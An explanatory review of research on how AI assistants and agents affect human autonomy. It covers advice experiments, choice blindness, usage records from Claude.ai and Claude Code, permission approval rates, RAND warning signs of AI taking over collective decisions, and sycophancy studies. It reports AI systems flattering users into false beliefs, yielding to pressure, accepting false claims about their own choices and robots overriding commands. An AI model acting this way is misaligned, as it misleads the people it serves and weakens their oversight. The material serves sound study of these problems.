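One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. The researchers assumed that someone who cared more about other people than about achievement would favour the party. One adviser recommended the party because being there shows that you care. A second recommended it because going would strengthen your reputation. A third recommended staying at home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

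People were asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision. In 40% of choices they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite of their decision, in 31% the one that matched both, and in 29% the one that matched only their decision.

People preferred a different recommendation argued from their own values, but the figures don't show that they care more about shared reasons than about shared conclusions. The cleanest test of shared reasons compares the two advisers who recommended the same decision, and the 2-point gap between them was not significant. Park and colleagues did not include an adviser that differed in both recommendation and values, which would have shown whether shared values mattered when the adviser disagreed.

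They also inferred which decision each participant favoured from the questionnaire instead of asking directly. A participant who values friendship slightly more than achievement may still want to prepare for her presentation. The adviser classed as disagreeing with her would then be the one that agreed with her.

Participants then considered new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisers would say. They could now decline to use any adviser, and did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about whom to let draft a message, and 38% about whom to let act for them. Among those who chose an adviser, the preference for the dissenting one disappeared. Compared with the earlier choices, the balance shifted by 13 points towards the adviser that matched both values and decision, although no adviser was a clear favourite.

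This makes sense if people want to hear a different view when they can still reject it, but don't want an agent to act on one. The change of task or the new option to decline could also explain it. The drafting tasks differed from the others, so only the rise from 12% to 38% is based on the same situations.

The choice of a dissenting adviser is some evidence that people don't only want an AI to agree with them. It doesn't show whether they would have followed the advice, because nobody had to make a decision. A useful follow-up would randomly assign each person one adviser and record what they decide. If people act on their own values, arguments that appeal to those values should influence their decisions more than other arguments.

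### Revealing the influence and letting people revise

Researchers can also tell people how an agent influenced them and ask whether they want to change their choice. Suppose Ines learns that her agent favoured the average because of a coin flip. If she still prefers the average, her choice no longer depends on her being unaware of the agent's bias. Her endorsement counts for more than ordinary endorsement on reflection because she knows more about where her choice came from.

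Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2017) tested this procedure in *Warning* with default options, which take effect unless a person changes them. Participants completed a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which medical treatments someone would want if too ill to say. The form's default, chosen at random, either accepted or rejected life-prolonging treatment. Half of the participants learned about the defaults before filling in the form and half after. According to Carnegie Mellon University, everyone then filled it in again with no defaults set.

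The defaults never affected people's general preference for comfort, which was apparently firm. But they affected choices about specific treatments, and the effect persisted in the final answers whether or not people had learned about the defaults in advance.

People who keep their choice after learning about the default can truthfully say they stood by it. But chance decided which default each person saw, so some of them would have stood by the opposite choice just as sincerely. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two methods an analyst's agent favours. If 80% of analysts choose the favoured method and 70% still choose it after hearing about the coin flip, most analysts in both groups have endorsed their choice, yet the lean effect has fallen only from 60 percentage points (80 - 20) to 40 (70 - 30). Researchers should therefore compare the revised choices of people who faced opposite leans,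 as well as asking each person whether she is satisfied.

People may also keep a choice for reasons unrelated to its merits. Changing it means admitting that the agent swayed them, which is embarrassing, particularly for an expert. Many people like to appear consistent, and redoing an analysis takes effort. Others may switch only to prove that nobody can manipulate them. Researchers can reduce embarrassment by keeping answers private, and reduce effort by preparing both versions of the analysis. They also need a comparison group that can revise its choices without learning about the influence.

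Learning about the coin flip wouldn't tell Ines about the few high earners, so her endorsement would rule out only one explanation, that she didn't know about the lean. To test for selective presentation as well, researchers have to give her the best case for the other method before she decides whether to revise.

### Defending a choice one never made

In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, they used sleight of hand to hand over the photograph each person had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave confident and detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

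*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with text written by AI. Fifty people picked the better chatbot answer in each of 20 pairs. Four times per person, the next page showed the rejected answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. People reported only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised that answer for its "specific and accurate information". Justifications like this one were no shorter than those for real choices and took no less time to write, so researchers couldn't have used either measure to identify them.

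Some people probably noticed more than they reported. The study counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly wrote that she had not chosen the answer shown. Some justifications described the answer the person had actually picked, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, some of them only in a final questionnaire. Paid online workers who suspect a fault in the website may also decide that it isn't their job to report it.

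The task was also partly a memory test, because people saw one of two unfamiliar texts again without the other beside it. They had little reason to care which text was better. Wu reports that when researchers reversed people's answers to moral questions, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes. An analyst who had spent an hour working with the median would surely notice if her report used the average instead.

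Wu also tested 15 language models, from 2025 or earlier, by telling each that it had chosen the answer it had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error while their earlier choice and reasoning were still in the conversation. When the earlier turn contained the choice but not the reasoning, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. This suggests that some models detected the error by comparing the claim with their earlier text, which they couldn't do if that text were missing.

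Like Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers, choice blindness suggests that a fluent explanation after a task is weak evidence of why someone chose as she did. People can produce such an explanation for a choice they never made, so they could also produce one for a choice an agent steered them into. But the justifications that matched people's original choices suggest that many explanations are not invented. An explanation is more informative if the person gives it before she meets the agent, or if it correctly predicts what she does in a new case.

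Asking people to explain can even create a preference. Wu cites studies in which researchers swapped people's choices between faces, and the swapped choices carried over into later ones. In others, researchers reversed people's answers about politics, which shifted how they intended to vote. An interviewer who wrongly tells Ines that she chose the average because it is simpler might therefore lead her to believe it.

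To test how firmly people hold a choice they made with an agent, researchers could replace it in the record with a different one. A participant who objects immediately would not defend just any choice the screen attributed to them. The objection doesn't show whether persuasion, deference, pressure or steering led to the original choice, because people can remember a choice whichever of these produced it.

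### Putting a price on the decision

Economists measure how much people want to decide by letting them pay for it. They usually offer a series of prices for keeping a decision or handing it over, then carry out one of the person's answers at random, so that it pays to answer honestly. But people also have an ordinary reason to keep a decision if they expect to do better than the delegate. Researchers have to subtract that:

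value of deciding = lowest payment for handing over - (expected result if she decides - expected result if the delegate decides)

Suppose a woman expects to earn $10 if she decides and $12 if an agent decides for her, but she won't hand over the decision unless she is also paid at least $1. She values deciding at 1 - (10 - 12) = $3, because keeping the decision means giving up both the $1 payment and the extra $2 she expects to earn if the agent decides.

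This calculation depends on what she really believes about the results, and people can be overconfident. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, avoided this problem by making the results equally good. In their main experiments, 1,422 people each made ten choices between two lotteries, one of which changed each time, so that the researchers could estimate a pair that the person liked equally. The researchers then measured how much each person would pay to pick from that pair instead of letting someone else pick.

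On average, people would pay 5% of the decision's expected value to choose for themselves. Among them, 54% would pay to choose, 19% would pay nothing either way, and 27% would pay to have someone else choose. Poor matching of the lotteries can't explain this, because people with very consistent answers would pay about the same, and choosing could have improved their results by less than 1%.

The average price fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss instead of a person. So people apparently pay partly to stop another person deciding for them. Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, likewise found that dislike of interference explained people's behaviour better than a taste for freedom or power. But Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) found in France and Japan that the only significant motive was self-reliance, which is closer to independence than to autonomy.

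Studies of delegation to AI also suggest that people like to make decisions themselves. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real payments in which people could delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI agent or to a human. People delegated too little to both, even when they knew the agents performed better, but were more willing to delegate to the AI. This fits with the lower price of avoiding a coin toss, although a coin toss is a poor substitute for an AI agent, which can choose better than chance.

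A refusal to delegate is harder to interpret when people don't know how well the agent performs. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation, people preferred an AI adviser that left them in control to an arrangement that performed better. The researchers had deliberately not told them how good the AI was, so they may have been cautious rather than eager to decide for themselves. An older experiment on quiz questions took into account who people thought would answer correctly. According to the encyclopedia entry *Control premium*, people bet on their own answers 65% of the time, although their estimates of who would be right justified doing so only 56% of the time.

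A price can show that someone cares who makes a decision. If she would pay to hand it over, she may be deferring without any pressure. But the price doesn't measure what influences her when she decides for herself. Ines might pay a lot to choose the method herself and then pick whichever one her agent had steered her towards. Freundt and colleagues also had to remove any reason to prefer one lottery over another, so they measured the wish to choose where people had little opportunity to act on their own reasons. The prices they measured were unrelated to scores on standard questionnaires about perceived freedom and control.

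### A combined protocol and what it would cost

Because each design leaves different explanations standing, researchers would learn more by combining them. An experiment based on Ines's task could work as follows:

1. Participants read that the city cares about both the typical trainee and the total gain in wages. They say which matters more to them before they meet the agent.
2. One coin flip decides whether the agent favours the average or the median. Another decides whether its reasons concern the city's aims or are fluent but irrelevant.
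3. Participants choose a method in private.
4. A random half learn about the coin flips and read the best case for the other method. The rest simply check their answer. Everyone can revise.
5. Participants explain an earlier minor choice, such as how to treat missing wages. For some of them, the record shows the option they rejected.
6. Participants state the lowest payment for which they would let the agent choose the method for a second dataset, and how well they expect each of them to do.

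Suppose the lean effect is 50 points with relevant reasons and 20 with irrelevant ones, an average of 35, and disclosure lowers it only to 30. Then most of the influence would have come through reasons that people still accepted after hearing the other side. If the effect were instead 40 points with either kind of reason, and disclosure cut it to 10, people would have been relying on the agent's word until they learned that a coin flip had decided which option it favored. Comparing people's final choices with the aims they stated at the start would show whether those choices suited their own values.

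A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups:

people per group = 16 × *p* × (1 - *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the typical share choosing the average. With *p* at 0.5, detecting a lean effect of 20 points takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.04 = 100 people per lean, or 200 in total. Detecting that the lean effect is 20 points larger with relevant reasons takes four times as many people, 800, because researchers must compare two differences, each with its own error. The same 800 people are enough to test whether disclosure changes the lean effect by 20 points. A baseline group of 100 people working without an agent would bring the total to 900. The swapped record and the price would take more time but wouldn't require more participants.

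More detailed questions require many more participants. Detecting a 10-point change in the lean effect would take 3,200 people instead of 800. Detecting a 20-point difference between how well disclosure works against irrelevant reasons and against relevant ones would also take 3,200. Researchers would need a third disclosure group of 400 people to learn whether the coin flip or the opposing arguments made people revise.

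These numbers are manageable with online volunteers but not with experts. Researchers could give each expert four decisions, with new coin flips for each, and reveal the flips only after the last decision. At best, 200 experts could provide the 800 choices, though four choices by one person usually provide less information than one choice each by four people. Even 200 is four times the number who worked with an agent in the trial with analysts.

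## Records of real use and simulated conversations

In most experiments on autonomy, people work on tasks the researchers invented. Records of real use show what people do with their own problems, often over many months. But these records usually have no comparison group, so they can't show what people would have chosen if the AI had recommended something else.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

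Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. A small model removed those with little bearing on anyone's beliefs or decisions, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the person had malicious aims. A larger model rated each of the remaining 110,233 for its potential to distort the person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. Other steps grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

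| What the conversation could distort | A severe example | How it most often happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms that a conspiracy is following the person | Flattering agreement with what the person already thought |
| Value judgements | The AI calls a partner toxic and says to leave | Verdicts on someone's character |
| Actions | The AI writes every message in a courtship, with instructions on when to send it | Complete scripts |

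Potential for harm can exist without actual harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what he knows about his illness. That gives her the potential to disempower him, even if she always acts as he would want. Similarly, an AI may write a break-up message that says exactly what the sender means.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorting beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% about health, and less than 1% about software development.

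To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales: the three kinds of potential and four conditions that might make harm more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI. The model gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would do so for everything except "severe". In a separate check, the small model wrongly removed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

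These checks are too small to show how common rare cases are. About 1,140 conversations received the severe rating for beliefs. If the larger model gave that rating by mistake to just one in 200 of the conversations it read, about 550 of them would be errors. The differences between subjects are more trustworthy, since an error rate that low couldn't explain a gap between 8% and less than 1%.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they seemed to have taken an action that conflicted with their values, such as sending a message the AI had written and then saying "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, because many people never return to report what happened. But the figures could also be too high, since the researchers had only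 a handful of known cases to test their ratings against. Regret is also an imperfect sign that an action conflicted with someone's values, because a person may regret a sincere message that ended a friendship.

Most people who had adopted a false belief showed no regret and kept believing it, so relying on complaints would miss many of the cases that matter most for autonomy.

Even a confirmed case doesn't show that the AI caused the harm. Many people already had a suspicion and asked the AI to confirm it, and some would have acted on it anyway. To find out how many, researchers would need to compare them with similar people whose AI had challenged the suspicion.

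### A rising trend and satisfied users

To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase.

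The increase may partly reflect a change in who gives feedback. Suppose that of 1,000 rated conversations, 400 are complaints about simple errors and 50 have worrying potential. If a better model halves the errors, 800 rated conversations remain, and the worrying share rises from 5% to about 6% even though the number of worrying conversations is still 50. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility and don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

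Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs up more often than average. This suggests that people seldom find these conversations unpleasant, so the problem is unlikely to show up in satisfaction ratings. It doesn't prove that people prefer such answers, since nobody saw a different answer to the same question.

Ratings like these also influence how companies train AI systems. Developers often decide what behaviour to reinforce by using a preference model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the model's highest-scoring answer from as many as 32 did not much change how often the answers were disempowering.

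### Who decides when an agent writes the code

Coding agents leave fuller records than chatbots because their logs include the agent's work as well as the conversation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the agent that advised the analysts in the Greenfields trial. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

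The 70% is weak evidence that people's own reasons determined the plans. The Greenfields analysts chose their own measure of productivity, so a log would probably record that decision as theirs, yet they followed the agent's randomly assigned preferences 86% of the time. The agent also often chooses the options. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code most often stopped work to offer a choice between approaches it had proposed (35% of stops).

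The 20% does not show a loss of autonomy either. An accountant who specifies which rules a program must enforce has little reason to care what the agent names the files. People whom the model rated as experts also delegated more. Each of their instructions led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices. This is consistent with considered deference, since experts are better able to judge the result. But the model rated expertise partly by how precise the instructions were, and an agent can do more with precise instructions whoever writes them.

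### What a low override rate means

When Claude Code asked permission for a single action, people approved 97% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A rejection rate of 3% could mean that the agent is good, that people have sensibly decided to check only what matters, or that they aren't paying attention. These invented people each receive 1,000 requests and reject 30:

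| Person | Bad requests | Bad requests rejected | Good requests rejected | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything, with a good agent | 20 | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Checks only actions that are hard to undo | 50 | 20 | 10 | 30, all easy to undo |
| Clicks through, with a poor agent | 100 | 10 | 20 | 90 |

Researchers can tell these people apart by planting bad requests, as they plant wrong advice in advice experiments. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

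That is good evidence of inattention, since the command was dangerous whatever the tester thought of the agent. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of human review.

People rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, perhaps because they care more about the plan than about each command, or because plans leave more room for disagreement. Approving commands without checking them can be a reasonable way to delegate after reading the plan carefully. It becomes a problem when someone believes she is still checking the commands, because she may then rely on a safeguard that isn't there.

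Interruptions are just as ambiguous. In Anthropic's February records, newer users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between starting and stopping). Anthropic thinks that experienced people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

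That is plausible, but people who approve each step can object by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt. The most experienced users are also the ones who liked the agent enough to keep using it. Not every interruption is an objection, since about 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### Warning signs for groups

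The US research organisation RAND has proposed using such records to find out whether people are gradually losing control of collective decisions. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them. A decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle a decision if they agree.

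In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, and there are ten such groups of three. If AI agents hold two of the seats, only one of the ten groups consists entirely of people. If they hold three, people cannot win a vote without an AI agent's support, while the three agents can decide every vote by themselves.

Counting committee seats misses what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control, in which an AI system shapes the options people vote on. For example, an all-human committee could vote freely after an AI had removed the best option from the list.

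In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests three practical warning signs: how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. He stresses the trends in these signs because each act of delegation may be sensible on its own.

A falling override rate would be the hardest of these to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in the last months of 2025, while the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct. The override rate would also miss agenda control, since people can't override the omission of an option they never knew about. Less time for people to decide and wider authority for the agent are clearer warnings, because both make it harder for people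 to act on their own reasons, even if the agent is excellent.

Trends can also change because the users change. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. Following the same people over time would reduce this problem.

### Benchmarks with simulated users

Researchers can give every AI system the same situation by simulating the person. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *HumanAgencyBench* for six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. One language model wrote 500 requests for each behaviour, and another scored the replies of 25 AI models.

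| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
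| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Each reply starts with ten points and loses some for each fault. For example, a student may ask for help working out why a statistic keeps falling, but ask not to be told the reason. The reply loses seven points if the assistant gives the answer anyway, and four if the assistant asks no guiding questions.

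Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the scoring model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The model appears to be a reasonable substitute for a group of ordinary raters, but people differ considerably about what supports a user's agency.

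Some of the scoring rules are also debatable. Under "defer important decisions", an assistant scores well by leaving the decision to the user, but a user who has thought about the decision and wants a recommendation may be acting autonomously in asking for one. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their choices are open to dispute and discourage developers from trying to maximise the scores.

The benchmark tests an assistant's conduct, not a person's autonomy, because the simulated user has no decision to make and no values to act against. Ines's agent could get full marks for asking what the city wanted to know and still never mention the few high earners. Whether that omission changed her choice would depend on what she already knew and how carefully she checked.

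In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 six-turn conversations between simulated teenagers or adults and ten leading models. A judge model rated the conversations on 809 measures of psychological, physical and social effects, including sense of agency. The ten models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for it. In 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the judge.

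These figures are compatible with the rates in Sharma and colleagues' records, although they look much worse. The benchmark deliberately creates situations in which an assistant might go wrong, whereas much of what people ask Claude is about software. The overall scores also combine so many topics that they are weak evidence about autonomy in particular.

Simulated users may not behave much like real ones. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), an ordinary language model told to play a user can stick to its task but doesn't converse like a real person. The paper's specially trained simulator produced valid conversations for 46.2% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. More natural conversations would make benchmarks fairer tests of assistants, but researchers would still need to study real people to find out whose choices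 change.

### Randomising real use

Researchers can study ordinary use and still have a comparison group. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combined an automated analysis of over 3 million conversations with a trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. The trial's outcomes included loneliness and dependence.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Both groups had to abstain so that they would have similar expectations and reasons to drop out.

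During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028), and people in that group reported more in-person contact with others. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

The experiment also had weaknesses. About 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the other group, so the people remaining in the two groups may have differed. An analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. Of those in the fourteen-day group who finished, 81% had abstained throughout. The experiment also excluded people who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week.

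Zhao and colleagues mainly studied loneliness and social contact, but also included a need-satisfaction scale. Perceived autonomy did not differ significantly between groups after the two weeks. Two weeks later, when people could use AI again, it was 0.18 standard deviations higher in the fourteen-day group. That result was borderline after correction for multiple tests (0.050), and only 442 people answered the follow-up. People may also have felt more autonomous because they had kept to a difficult commitment.

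None of this shows whether AI steered anyone's choices. To study that, researchers could ask people about a real decision they expected to make within two weeks, such as whether to accept a job, and what mattered most to them in making it. They would then randomly assign people to have no access to an AI system, access to one that first asks for their own view, or access to one that gives a recommendation straight away. The researchers could compare how well each group's final decisions matched what people had said mattered, without having to steer anyone towards a worse choice.

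## Tests of whether the artificial agent acts on its own judgement or complies

An artificial agent can also give in to a person. Suppose Ines's agent recommends the median, she replies that she is sure the average is right, and the agent agrees. It may have responded to a good reason if she also pointed out a flaw in the wage records, but if she only insisted, it complied, and she would be wrong to treat its agreement as a second opinion.

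### What autonomy means for a machine

Researchers who call a machine autonomous may mean only that it acts without human input, as a thermostat does, or that it chooses how to reach a goal people have set, or that it sets its own goals. Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues (2024) use the second sense in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace*. Their agent decides and acts without constant instruction but cannot change the overall goal.

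None of these senses requires the machine to have experiences. A chess program chooses its moves whether or not it feels anything. Researchers can likewise study compliance without knowing whether an agent has experiences, by checking whether its answer depends on the evidence or on what the user seems to want. They can also run the same conversation with a language model again and change only the user's opinion, which they can't do with a person.

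### How autonomous a machine seems

The Robot Autonomy Perception Scale has 15 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Three statements cover each of five abilities: sensing, planning, acting, pursuing goals and working without outside control. One example is "The robot makes its own choices". In *Toward RAPS*, Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested the scale on 76 people playing a game in which a remote robot collected resources for them. The robot's average rating was 4.10 when it asked them what to collect next, 4.43 when it asked them to confirm its choice, and 4.86 when it simply announced its choice.

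Sousa Silva and colleagues describe a robot that asks questions it doesn't need answered as acting less autonomous than it is. Participants did have more say when the robot asked, so they weren't simply fooled. Their ratings of the robot's freedom from outside control changed most clearly, while their ratings of its ability to sense its surroundings did not change. The scores for the separate parts of the scale are therefore more informative than the total.

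The Perceived Agency Scale covers more than autonomy. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* states that people perceive agency when an entity's actions seem driven mainly by its own thoughts and feelings. Some of the 13 scored items fit that definition, such as whether the entity "wanted to perform these actions". Others concern versatility, including how well it would host a dinner party, an item on which a robot that obeyed every order could score well.

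A description alone can greatly change how autonomous people rate an agent. In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025), 855 people read about a human or robot selling used cars. Some sellers set their own prices, while others had to settle them with a manager. People rated the autonomy of sellers who set their own prices at 5.44 out of 7 and that of the others at 3.81 (d = 1.36). However, the text also called the first group highly competent and the second limited in competence, and one of the three rating items was about skill, so some of the difference reflects competence rather than autonomy.

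*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion. In the first, people who read that Corion could switch itself on and change its goals rated its autonomy at 74.7 out of 100, while those who read that it was not autonomous rated it at 11.6. This difference mostly confirms that participants had read the description. The second experiment is more informative because its descriptions covered only whether Corion could sense and feel. Reading that it could raised autonomy ratings by about 37 points (d = 1.64). A chatbot that expresses emotion might therefore seem to act on its own judgement even when it does whatever the user says.

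Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, varied how autonomous people thought a Pepper robot was. This changed how sincere they rated the robot but had no significant effect on other aspects of trust.

### Scoring what agents do unprompted

In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) tries to measure how far AI systems actually direct themselves. The scale scores seven areas, such as memory over time and the formation of goals, from 0 (inert) to 5 (sets and revises its own goals). Each system gets separate scores for when it is working with a user and when it is idle.

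In Presgraves's Idle-Gap Test, the tester removes every prompt, schedule and outside event that could trigger the system. A system that then does nothing can score no more than 3 for idle behaviour. Claude Code averaged 2.29 at work and 0.57 when idle, because its idle activity came from schedules that users had set. Airi, a companion system, averaged 3.71 at work and 3.86 when idle, and was the only one of the six systems to pass the test.

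These scores are weak evidence. Presgraves was the only rater and had built Airi, the system that scored highest. Presgraves studied Airi directly for about eleven months but scored the other five mainly from documents and other public information. The paper discloses all this and calls the five scores provisional. A much better test would use several independent raters working from records that hid each system's name.

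The Idle-Gap Test also has a problem, because unprompted activity is a poor guide to whether an agent complies. The test allows an internal clock to wake the system, as long as what the system then does comes from its internal state and isn't predictable from the clock. A program that woke every hour and posted a random line from its own logs would come close to passing without judging anything. Conversely, Ines's agent could be idle between conversations and still stick to the median for good reasons when she objects.

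### Initiative and disobedience in joint tasks

Salikutluk and colleagues built a computer game in which a person and an artificial agent sort books and documents in an office. Some steps require both of them. Fifty people played, ten with each of five versions of the agent. The versions differed in what the agent did when, for example, a delivery arrived while it was clearing rubbish.

| Version | When something more urgent came up | Average team score | Rated autonomous (1 to 5) | Rated intelligent (1 to 5) |
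|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Carried on | 206 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Low | Asked what to do | 197 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Moderate | Suggested a switch and waited | 203 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| High | Switched and told the person | 211 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive | Did any of these, depending on the situation | 220 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The adaptive agent switched between levels of autonomy by fixed rules. When it was confident about which label the person needed, it brought that label; otherwise it asked. According to the paper's abstract, teams performed best with this agent, but none of the differences in score was significant. Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with the high-autonomy and adaptive versions. The adaptive agent was rated significantly more intelligent than the agent with no autonomy, but not significantly more intelligent than the other versions.

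People rated the high version as more autonomous than the adaptive one, but rated the adaptive one slightly higher for appearing to make its own decisions (4.1 against 3.8). With ten people per version, the difference in decision ratings may be due to chance, or people may have counted the adaptive version's choice of when to ask as a decision.

Even the high version, which could question a command it assessed as poor, obeyed unless the person accepted its alternative. Some people also adapted to the high version. When it brought a label of the wrong colour, they changed their own plans to use that label.

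In *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust*, Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues (2026) studied robots that didn't always obey. In four online experiments, people told an on-screen robot which of several boxes to collect, each worth some number of points. Some robots occasionally took a different box. Helpful robots did this to get the person a better result, while others chose one that gave the same result. People then played a game that measured how much they trusted the robot.

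People generally trusted the robot more when its disobedience helped than when it changed nothing, except when the robot was unreliable at avoiding losses. Trust was unrelated to how much control people felt they had, so a company that measured only customers' trust in such a robot could miss that they felt less in control.

Ratings of control also depended on the setting. In the first two experiments, people felt more in control with the robot whose disobedience made no difference to the result, and in the last two they felt more in control with the helpful robot. The first two experiments also included random robots and robots with no autonomy, which may have changed what people compared each robot with. Either rating is reasonable, because the helpful robot overrides the person's choice of box but serves their goal.

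Ratings of how much people felt they were acting jointly with the helpful robot fell into two clusters, so the average would describe few of the ratings. Some people apparently saw the robot as a good teammate and others as a machine that didn't listen.

### Whether a language model keeps its answer

The most common test of compliance in language models is to ask a question, object to the answer and see whether the model changes it. Researchers call a model's tendency to side with the user "sycophancy".

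In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions to eight models. After the model's first answer, a scripted user pushed a particular answer three times, more firmly each time. When a question had a known answer, the user always pushed a wrong one. Two other models labelled the replies. The table shows how often a model ended up endorsing the pushed answer, excluding conversations in which it endorsed that answer from the start.

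| Kind of question | Endorsed the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where the user's error takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| Quantities nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

A single rate of sycophancy for each model would hide these differences. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than plain repetition. Of the final endorsements, 84% first appeared right after the first push.

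On the harder puzzles, Yang and colleagues found that models gave up their answer in only 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle without pressure, but adopted the user's answer in 35.5% when they could rarely solve it. They call the second kind of yielding deference. A model that can't solve a puzzle has no sound judgement of its own to abandon, but the user's confidence doesn't prove the answer right, and it would be better to reply that the answer is uncertain.

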